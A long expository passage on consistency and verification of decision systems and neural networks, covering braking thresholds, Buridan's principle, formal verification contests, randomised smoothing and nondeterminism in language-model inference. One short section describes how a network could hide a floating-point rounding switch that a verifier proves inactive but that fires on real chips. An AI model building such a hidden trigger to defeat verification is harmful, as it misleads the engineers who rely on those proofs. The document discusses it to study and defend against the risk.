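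Exact consistency over "nearby" inputs is therefore the wrong requirement, because it treats closeness as equivalence, which makes every distance equivalent to every other. A better specification defines which decisions are acceptable at each distance and requires the zone where both are acceptable to be at least twice as wide as the sensor's largest error. For a sensor that may be wrong by 0.1 metres either way, that zone must be at least 0.2 metres wide. The controller may then switch at any point in the zone that is at least the sensor's largest error away from both edges. This requirement is adequate completeness with a margin, and a threshold can satisfy it.

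Sometimes no such zone exists. At 35 metres per second, the car in the example needs 122.5 metres to stop but covers only 105 before the light turns red. From 110 metres away, it can neither stop in time nor reach the light before it turns red unless it brakes or accelerates harder, and no choice of threshold will help. The designer has to lower the speed or lengthen the yellow phase.

### Memory of the previous decision

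Many controllers also use hysteresis, where the threshold depends on the previous decision. A car might start braking at 40 metres but release the brake only at 42, so readings that alternate between 39.9 and 40.1 no longer switch the brake on and off.

The drawback of hysteresis is that at 41 metres the car brakes only if it was already braking. The definition of consistency allows this because it compares inputs in the same internal state. Within each state, however, there is still a boundary. If we fix the state as "not braking" and repeat the thousand steps, two distances 0.1 metres apart must still lead to different decisions. Hysteresis prevents flicker after the first decision, but the car releases the brake later and engineers must test each input in each state.

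### Networks with an "undecided" label

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) built the undecided band into a neural network. Most earlier work dealt with local robustness, which guarantees that the label stays the same within a distance ε of one particular input. As the chain implies, a useful classifier cannot have this property at every input. Leino and colleagues call a network globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other get different labels, unless at least one of the labels is "undecided".

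Their network computes a score yᵢ for each class i. Let j be the class with the highest score, and let Kᵢ be an upper bound on how much yᵢ can change per unit of change in the input. The extra label gets the score

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all classes i other than j.

This assumes the worst case, in which the highest score falls and another score rises as fast as possible. The network answers j only if yⱼ would still be the highest score.

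For the brake, the two scores could be 40 − d and d − 40, each with K = 1. With a radius of 0.05 metres, the undecided label scores 0.1 more than the losing class, so the network abstains between 39.95 and 40.05 metres. This band is 0.1 metres wide, which is enough to prevent two inputs 0.1 metres apart from getting opposite definite labels. If both get a definite label, the point halfway between them lies within 0.05 metres of each and must share both labels, so the labels must be the same.

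The width of the band depends on how tight the bounds are. If the engineer could only show that K is at most 2, the band would be twice as wide for no benefit. Leino and colleagues multiply bounds for the separate layers, which can greatly overestimate K, and train the network to keep the product small. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their upper bound was 15.8, and they found an actual rate of change of at least 11.0.

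The certifiable network was less accurate, however, labelling 77.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. Only 58.4% were both labelled correctly and certified, meaning that no change within the radius could alter the label. The radius was 36/255, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Shifting each of an image's 3,072 colour values by two-thirds of one brightness level, out of 255, is enough to reach this limit.

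*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) raised the certified figure for CIFAR-10 to 81.7% with a much larger network and additional synthetic training images. ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, remains difficult. A network with two billion parameters was correct on 57.0% of ImageNet images and certifiably correct on 41.2%. A second network, trained for a radius of 1, was correct on 41.0% and certifiably correct on 22.4%. A system that accepted only the second network's certified answers would be undecided or wrong on more than three-quarters of the images.

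The certifying code can also be faulty. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) tested Leino and colleagues' implementation on a network that reads handwritten digits. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled them in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The code then certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly labelled and robust, but they found alterations within the stated radius that changed the label for 8,682 of the certified images. Another bug made the code certify any output in which all classes had equal scores, although such an input lies exactly on the boundary and the only right answer is "undecided". They wrote a replacement that uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and proved its code correct.

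Another approach uses the network's confidence as the band, so that answers below a threshold count as undecided. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) introduced a strict version, in which no input within ε of a confidently classified input may get a different label, even with low confidence. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) object in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that this rules out harmless cases. If a small change turns "dog" at 95% confidence into "cat" at 60%, a system that rejects everything below 80% will never act on the second answer. Their weaker version forbids a different label only when the network is confident in both answers.

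Athavale and colleagues' tool can prove such properties for networks with 500 hidden neurons, compared with 15 for the earlier method. For a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor values, with a tolerance of 0.01 on each, the tool proved the weaker property at a 90% confidence threshold and found a counterexample at 60%. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also uses global robustness as its main example.

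A proof of this kind can be empty, because a network that is always undecided is globally robust. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which networks built from logic gates become globally robust. For the larger input changes tested on one data set, no valid input reached that threshold, so the guarantee covered no answers. An engineer should therefore check how often the network answers, as well as what has been proved about its answers.

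Even a good proof does not establish how to handle cases in the low-confidence band. Athavale and colleagues suggest that a person could inspect them, which is practical for a medical scan but not for a car half a second from an obstacle.

### Buridan's Principle

So far, the controller has always produced one of its permitted outputs on time. Lamport argues that no physical device with a continuous input and discrete outputs can guarantee this. He names the principle after Jean Buridan, the medieval philosopher associated with a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

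The proof assumes that a physical system's state at any later time depends continuously on its starting state. Let p(d) be the position of a brake valve one second after the sensor receives distance d, with 1 for fully on and 0 for fully off. If p is 1 at 0 metres and 0 at 100 metres, continuity means it takes every value in between. Some small range of distances therefore leaves the valve partly on after one second. Waiting two seconds may shrink that range but cannot eliminate it. The thousand steps prove that a yes-or-no rule must jump somewhere, and Lamport's argument adds that a physical device cannot be guaranteed to complete the jump by a deadline.

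Lamport rejects the common objection that random vibration will always tip the balance. He argues that vibration makes it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but if the ball's position is random, vibration is as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall. Quantum mechanics is harder to rule out as an exception, because some measurements seem to give only discrete results. Lamport analyses one such device and finds that the principle still applies, but admits that he has no general proof. No experiment could show that a decision takes unlimited time, so in practice the principle means that a decision may occasionally take much longer than expected.

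This matters for completeness because a real-time output that misses its deadline counts as no output. The repaired braking table has a row for every pair of speed and distance, but a device that implements it cannot guarantee an output by the deadline for every physical input. Formal completeness under a deadline can therefore be probable at best.

Digital electronics do not avoid the problem, because the signal from a radar or camera starts out continuous and a converter has to decide whether each voltage is above or below a certain level. Once the resulting ones and zeros are stable, a neural network on a chip can finish on schedule. But if 0 volts stands for zero and 5 volts for one, the converter's output may still be at 2.5 volts when the next circuit reads it, and different circuits may read it differently. Sampling does not restore consistency either, since a converter that rounds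 to whole metres turns 40.49 into 40 and 40.51 into 41.

Engineers accept this because the risk falls very quickly with waiting time. In a simple model, a circuit's distance from its balance point grows as u₀exp(t/τ), where u₀ is the starting distance and τ depends on the circuit. The circuit has decided once the distance reaches 1. If u₀ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the probability that the circuit is still undecided at time t is exp(−t/τ). A circuit that makes a million such decisions per second would fail about once every eight minutes if it waited 20τ each time, and about once in 7,500 years if it waited 40τ.

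Designers can therefore make this failure much rarer than component breakdowns. In Lamport's example, a processor checks whether another device needs attention. It can delay its response by three instructions to give the circuit time to settle. Lamport estimates that some computers probably failed this way once or twice a week before designers recognised the problem.

The exponential fall is a property of a well-designed circuit, but a car's driving software does not automatically share it. Software that chooses between stopping and going every tenth of a second can keep alternating near the boundary, like Lamport's driver, who switches between brake and accelerator in front of the train. The car may then end up on the track even though its circuits decide on time in every cycle.

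## Formal proofs about individual neural networks

The globally robust networks in the last section get their guarantee from their design and training. Engineers can also try to prove mathematically that a finished network makes the same decision for every input in a chosen region. This is called formal verification, and it covers every input in the region, whereas a test covers only one.

The region is usually a box around one input, in which each value may vary within a stated range. If a network labels a photograph "pedestrian", the proof must show that the pedestrian score exceeds every other score throughout the box. The box contains far too many pictures to test one by one.

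### Bounding an output by hand

A small network illustrates the method. It has two inputs, x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, and the output is h₁ + h₂. The claim to prove is that the output stays above 0.7.

The simplest method pushes intervals through the network. The smallest value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. The value of x₁ + x₂ − 1 also lies between 0.3 and 0.7. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output lies between 0.6 and 1.4. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The lower bound of 0.6 assumes that x₂ is 0.6 in the first unit and 0.4 in the second, which is impossible because both units receive the same x₂.

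A better method passes formulas through the network instead of numbers. Both hidden units are positive throughout the region, so the output is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1. The x₂ terms cancel, so the output's true range is 0.8 to 1.2, and the claim holds.

This works less neatly if a unit is sometimes zero. Suppose x₂ may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0, and the new claim is that the output stays below 1.25. Now x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.7, so no single straight line describes h₁. A verification tool can replace h₁ with a line that never falls below it, here 0.875(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). The second unit is still positive throughout, so the output is at most

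1.875x₁ + 0.125x₂ − 0.9125,

which never exceeds 1.275. Plain intervals would have given 1.8, but 1.275 still does not prove the claim.

### Branch and bound

The tool can now split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.2. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is zero and the output is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is at most 1.1. The two cases cover every input, so the output stays below 1.25.

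This procedure is called branch and bound. The tool computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose to settle the claim, and continues until it has proved every part or found an input for which the claim is false. It can also split the input region. In the original example, cutting the range of x₂ into pieces of width w raises the plain interval bound from 0.6 to 0.8 − w. The claim requires a value above 0.7, so halves are not enough because they give exactly 0.7, but quarters give 0.75 and prove it.

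Splitting the input ranges suits networks with few inputs. For a small image with 3,072 colour values, halving each range would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so tools usually split on the hidden units instead. This can also produce too many cases, up to 2ⁿ for n units whose sign is uncertain.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known early success concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype, each with 300 hidden units. Each network takes five inputs describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

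Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their tool therefore splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. It looks for a counterexample by treating the value entering each ReLU and the value leaving it as separate variables, which need not match the ReLU function at first, and then corrects the mismatches one by one. In their experiments, the tool could ignore many of the units.

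They proved, for example, that the networks they checked always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never advise it when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Such properties are more useful than a guarantee about one test example, because "far enough away" covers a large share of the network's possible inputs.

Researchers still use these networks as a standard problem, checking four properties on all 45 networks and six more on a single network each, for a total of 186 questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, Vibecheck, took less than ten seconds on nearly all of them.

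The answer was yes for 139 questions and no for 47. Each "no" comes with a specific encounter in which the network violates the property, which engineers can investigate. Such an encounter would not necessarily end in a collision, particularly if a separate component guards the network while it runs.

### What verification tools managed in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for neural network verification tools. The organisers run each team's tool on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The following year's contest had 11 teams, 13 tools and 30 sets.

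The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. In the main track of 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a great deal between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
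| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of verification depends on a network's operations as well as its size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool settled every question about it, though in some of those questions only one pixel could change. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain multiplications and exponentials that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The contest's transformers have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification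 feasible.

These shares do not apply to images in general, because the people who proposed the problems chose them to be informative. For the CIFAR-100 networks, they removed images that a simple method could verify. For the transformers, they also removed images for which an ordinary attack found a counterexample.

Consistency is defined by comparing a network's output for x with its output for x′, which involves two runs of the same network. The contest's file format could not express such properties until 2026, and most of the 2026 problems still involve only one run at a time.

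### When the prover is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer in the main track. Agate gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck gave none and came second, although two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The count mixes invalid counterexamples, which waste engineers' time, with false proofs, which could put a dangerous network on the road.

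False proofs are also harder to catch. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample, so a false proof is not penalised unless someone finds an input that refutes it. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the contest could not have confirmed them, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems.

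Some problem sets address this by hiding known counterexamples that are hard to find. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require every tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids branch and bound because it never looks inside the network. It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when random noise is added to the input:

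g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c).

Here η is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ on every input value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for g. If f gives the leading label with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2, then g gives the same label to every input within a distance of

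R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the leading label from all others. If the input is a distance R from the boundary, the noisy input stays on the leading label's side with probability Φ(R/σ). Moving the input R toward the boundary reduces this probability to 1/2, and the leading label loses its majority.

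Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so engineers estimate it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph get the label "pedestrian". Since 0.9931 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.001, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies get that label, the radius rises only to 1.91. If only 520 of 1,000 copies get it, p might be below 1/2, and the procedure abstains.

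The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence, up to one in 1,000 certification attempts could produce a false certificate on average. The guarantee also applies to g, which the car can only estimate, so on a nearby photograph the car has to draw fresh noise and may abstain or, very occasionally, return a different label.

A certified label can also be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses smoothing to measure the strength of attacks, and defines a strong attack as one surrounded by a large region in which the smoothed classifier certifiably gives the same incorrect label.

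Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs as correctly labelled within a radius of 0.5. Each photograph has 150,528 colour values, and shifting every one by a third of a brightness level moves the photograph a distance of 0.5. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that later researchers enlarged the radii by training on deliberately altered images. It also describes several negative results about smoothing.

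Ladner and colleagues report more recent figures for six networks built with current training methods that make branch and bound easier. These figures let each colour value change within a fixed range instead of limiting the overall distance from the original image, so they are not directly comparable with those for smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the best network was correct on 83.5% of unaltered images and certifiably correct on 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2/255. At 8/255, the certified share was at most 35.5%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was at most 28.4% even at 1/255. For one of the six networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of the images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

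### Building consistency into the network

Sometimes the design of a network makes a search for counterexamples unnecessary. Suppose a pedestrian detector should give the same score to a picture x and its mirror image Mx. An engineer can take any trained network g and use

f(x) = ½[g(x) + g(Mx)].

Mirroring a picture twice restores it, so f(Mx) = ½[g(Mx) + g(x)] = f(x). This proves that f is consistent under mirroring for every possible picture, including random static. Computing f requires running g twice. The same averaging works for any finite group of transformations, such as the four quarter-turns of a picture.

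In other tasks the output should change along with the input. If an intruder approaches an aircraft from the left instead of the right, left and right turns in the advice should swap too. A designer can guarantee this by mirroring every encounter in which the intruder is on the left, running the network on the mirrored version, and swapping left and right in its advice.

Exact symmetry can be unsafe, however. A head-on encounter with another aircraft is its own mirror image, so the advice must stay the same when left and right are swapped. That excludes both "turn left" and "turn right", the only safe answers. Lamport's driver has much the same problem with the tree in the middle of the road. The designer has to break the symmetry, for instance by requiring both aircraft to turn right.

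A design can also guarantee a monotonic relation, in which raising one input never lowers the output. A braking network could take speed and the negative of the distance as its inputs and use only weights that are zero or positive. Weighted sums with such weights preserve order, and so does ReLU, so a higher speed or a shorter distance can never reduce the braking. However, such a network can only compute curves whose slope stays the same or increases, so the designer has to add a cap at the car's maximum deceleration.

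Ordinary training offers no such guarantee. In the 2026 contest, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties in one set of problems, which, judging by its name, concerned monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks. The organisers had not yet obtained a description of the set, so it is unclear how much those failures would matter in flight.

Building a symmetry into a network requires a formula for the transformation. There is a formula for mirroring an image, but not for turning a photograph of a street at noon into one of the same street at dusk.

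### Pixel distance and meaning

Proofs about boxes have a similar difficulty, because equivalent photographs can differ in almost every pixel. A box that covers every pixel's full range from black to white would contain every possible picture, including pictures with pedestrians and pictures without them.

Some of the contest's problems are meant to define regions by meaning instead. The MetaRoom problems test whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, proving 93 properties and refuting six. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

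Another set of questions puts a second network in front of the classifier to generate slanted versions of a handwritten digit. A proof covers every slant the generator can produce. Several tools settled all 72 of these questions, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. The proofs apply to real handwriting only to the extent that the generator imitates it well, and they do not establish how well it does.

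The sentence classifiers in the table decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. To set the problem, researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways, turned the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box that contained them. A proof covers the whole box, but a rewording that nobody thought of may lie outside it. The 662 counterexamples are points in the boxes, and some may not correspond to any sentence.

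### Points that nobody tested

A proof about the box around one photograph also does not cover other photographs. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a verifier can check 10,000 boxes. But a new photograph will almost certainly differ from each of those images by far more than 2/255 in at least one pixel value, so it will lie outside every box.

The certified share of 66.0% was measured on test images. It estimates how often a proof would succeed on new images of the same kind, but guarantees nothing about any particular one. To get a guarantee for an image from its camera, a car would have to produce a new proof while driving. Branch and bound may take minutes per image, and smoothing may need thousands of runs of the network. Leino and colleagues' design can produce the proof in a single pass because the network computes its "undecided" score along with the others.

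Networks with few inputs avoid this limitation. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of speeds and positions. Another set of problems, about networks that certify the safety of simple controllers, covers the entire bounded range of two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of these problems, proving the property in six and refuting it in the other six.

### From real numbers to hardware

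Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the chips that run it round their results. A common 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, so a chip using it that computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets the correct answer, 1.

An attacker could use such a sum as a switch that does nothing when the result is 1 and adds a large amount to the network's score for "empty road" when the result is 0. The switch would operate every time the network ran on the car's chip, even though a verifier would correctly prove that it never operates in real-number arithmetic.

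In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of a chip's operations. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. The certifier that Tobler and colleagues wrote uses exact fractions, which remove rounding from the proof but not from the network. Szász and colleagues argue that a guarantee about the rounded output is much harder to compute, especially if the order of operations can vary.

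The risk from rounding errors is smaller for a network trained honestly than for one designed to deceive. One precaution is to prove a stronger claim than necessary. The true minimum in the worked example is 0.8, and its margin of 0.1 above the required 0.7 is far larger than the rounding errors possible in so small a network. A larger network needs a proven limit on its rounding errors on the chip that will run it.

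The contest's organisers have met the same problem with counterexamples. In 2026 they gave full points for a counterexample that came within 0.0001 of violating the property when they ran the network, but they did not count it against a tool that had proved the property. They accept that borderline cases may still give different results on other software.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) proposes either modelling floating-point rounding in full or using quantised networks, which restrict their numbers to a small set of fixed values. If such a network adds in whole numbers and the sums stay within range, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. That would also remove one reason why a network can give different outputs for the same input.

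## Experiments that repeat the same input

Rounding also affects repeatability, the weakest form of consistency. Large language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even after their operators switch off all deliberate randomness. A trained network with fixed weights ought not to do this, since it is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations.

### Why the output varies

The most obvious cause of different outputs is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, two runs pick the same one only 58% of the time. Users can turn off the randomness by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the software always take the token with the highest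 score. They can also keep the randomness but fix its seed, the number from which the computer calculates its random draws.

The scores themselves can also change slightly, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, as it did on the chips that misled the verifiers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by an AI company, gives this example:

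(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

When the researchers added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different totals.

A common explanation for why the order of addition would change between runs is that a graphics processor has many cores working at once, and the order depends on which core finishes first. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the problem this way. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab consider this explanation incomplete. They repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical bits each time. Some operations do depend on which core finishes first, but a language model normally uses none of them when it computes an answer.

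They attribute the differences to batch size instead, meaning the number of requests a server processes together, which depends on how busy it is. With many requests, each core can handle whole sums, but with only a few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between them. Splitting a sum can change how it is rounded. For example, adding 0.1, 10²⁰, −10²⁰ and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.3, while adding the two halves separately and then combining them gives 0. The correct total is 0.4. The errors in a real network are usually tiny, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one scores higher.

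Such a server may well be repeatable, therefore, if we count every user's requests as part of its input, but a user who controls only one prompt will still see different answers to the same prompt.

Other users can affect the output more directly in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or "experts". *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of expert can depend on the other text in the batch when experts have limited capacity. If an expert has room for 100 tokens and 101 qualify, one is sent to another expert or skipped. The resulting change in that token's calculation can affect the output far more than rounding does.

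Hidden state is another cause of different outputs from the same input. A server may store its intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them later, or delete them and compute them again in a different order. A fair test of repeatability has to restore the same state before each run.

A company may update a model without changing its name or telling its users. The weights are then no longer fixed, so comparing last month's answer with today's doesn't measure the repeatability of either version. Hardware changes can also affect responses. Yuan and colleagues report significantly different responses after changes in the number or version of graphics processors in the conference version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

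### One prompt, a thousand times

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would be identical less than 8% of the time.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so this difference is harmless.

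The researchers then replaced the model's kernels (the small programs that run on the graphics processor) with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of how many other requests are in the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. This is strong evidence that batch size caused the variation in this test, although the test covered only one prompt and one model.

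LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. SGLang is an open-source program for running language models on servers. With 50 trials per test, SGLang's normal mode produced between 1 and 18 different outputs, and its deterministic mode produced only one in every test. LMSYS also made random sampling repeatable by calculating the random numbers from a seed supplied with each request.

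In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server handling about six new requests per second, to see how differences spread. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched immediately after it. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so a single change affects everything that follows. Comparing texts position by position exaggerates the mismatch somewhat, because one extra word shifts all the later ones.

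### The cost of determinism

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the size of the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual kernels and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the usual kernels. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34% with its two faster attention kernels (attention is the step that relates each token to earlier ones). It still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

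Making one user's request deterministic can also slow down requests from users who do not need determinism. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second.

Their alternative is to generate tokens with the fast kernels and then check them in groups of a fixed size, so that the order of addition in the check never changes. If a token differs, the system discards it and every token after it, then continues from the last match. More than half of the requests needed no recomputation. In the worst of their offline tests, the system recomputed 11% of tokens.

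*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes the batch size instead. The system processes each prompt alone, then fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries while generating the answer. For a batch of 32 requests, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. The paper proves that other requests in the batch cannot change an answer, but this guarantee does not extend to different hardware, kernel versions or number formats.

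### When deterministic modes are not deterministic

Batch size is only one of the things that vary on a server. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore also varied how the server divided long prompts, whether it read a passage as part of the prompt or generated it token by token, and whether it reused stored results. They compared the complete lists of next-token scores bit by bit, which is stricter than comparing the text. Each configuration faced 784 comparisons per model:

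| Software and mode | Attention kernel | Matches, Llama 3.1 8B | Matches, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | FlashAttention 3 | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, normal | FlashAttention 3 | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 402 | 338 |
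| Vosti | Triton | 784 | 784 |

The deterministic modes mostly worked on the Llama model, but all failed some comparisons of every kind on the Gemma model, partly because one kernel's method depended on the longest text in the batch. Qin and colleagues do not consider every mismatch a bug, and many mismatches would not change the chosen token. Still, an engineer cannot assume that a setting tested on one model will work on another. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* lists the models its developers have validated and says only that others "may also work".

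Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, has a computer-checked proof that none of these variations can change the scores. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler and the graphics processor work correctly, and it covers a single processor running one fixed configuration. Vosti does not yet support mixture-of-experts models. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but slower than SGLang's deterministic ones.

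### A camera network in a car

These experiments all used language models in data centres. A vision network on a car's own computer should be easier to make repeatable, because it has no other users. If it always processes the same number of camera images at the same resolution, its kernels should not change the order of addition, and a quantised network would be unaffected even if the order did change.

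This is an inference from how the hardware works, and engineers would need to check it on the actual chip. They would have to replay recorded images, since two photographs of a motionless street still differ in sensor noise. They should also replay the timing, because if a busy computer drops a frame on one run but not on another, the network receives different inputs from the same recording. A new chip or software library could also change the result, so engineers have to repeat the test whenever either changes.

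### Eight successes out of eight

For systems that carry out tasks in many steps, identical text matters less than whether every attempt succeeds. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99.5% of the time completes about 90% of its tasks, if errors are independent and any one of them is fatal. If the runs are independent too, the probability of completing the same task eight times out of eight is

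0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

The 2024 benchmark τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on conversations with a simulated customer, introduced this measure as pass^k. If an agent completes task t with probability pₜ, pass^k is the average of pₜᵏ over all tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored below 25% for k = 8 on the retail tasks.

An agent with a 90% chance of completing each task has a pass^8 of 43%. Some tasks are harder than others, however, and for the same average success rate, these differences can only raise pass^8. If an agent always completes half of the tasks and completes the other half 80% of the time, its average is 90% but its pass^8 is 58%. If it always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, both figures are 90%.

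In Gond and colleagues' data, repeatability varied widely between kinds of input. With every request in deterministic mode, 4,096 requests based on scientific papers needed 3,351 corrections, while 4,096 based on chatbot conversations needed 96.

Runs may also depend on each other. If a faulty database makes all eight runs in a group fail together, fewer failures fall in other groups, so pass^8 is higher for the same average success rate. Dependence can also lower pass^8. For example, a program that runs out of memory and restarts on every tenth run succeeds 90% of the time, but only 20% of sequences of eight consecutive runs avoid the failure.

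If an agent were repeatable and the customer said exactly the same thing every time, the agent's pass^8 would rise to its single-run success rate. The agent would complete the same number of tasks on average, but it would fail the same tasks every time, so a tester could find the failures by running each task once.

### What engineers gain from repeatability

Repeatability makes faults much easier to trace. Suppose a fault occurs in eight of 1,000 runs, the same rate as the "New York City" answer. An engineer who tries to reproduce it with 50 runs has a 67% chance of never seeing it, and needs 373 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The engineer then needs as many runs again to check the repair. With a repeatable system, one run is enough for each check, if the engineer has recorded the input and the state. Certification also relies on repeatable tests, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*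 (Zietsman, 2026) argues that aviation's usual method fails when a system samples its outputs.

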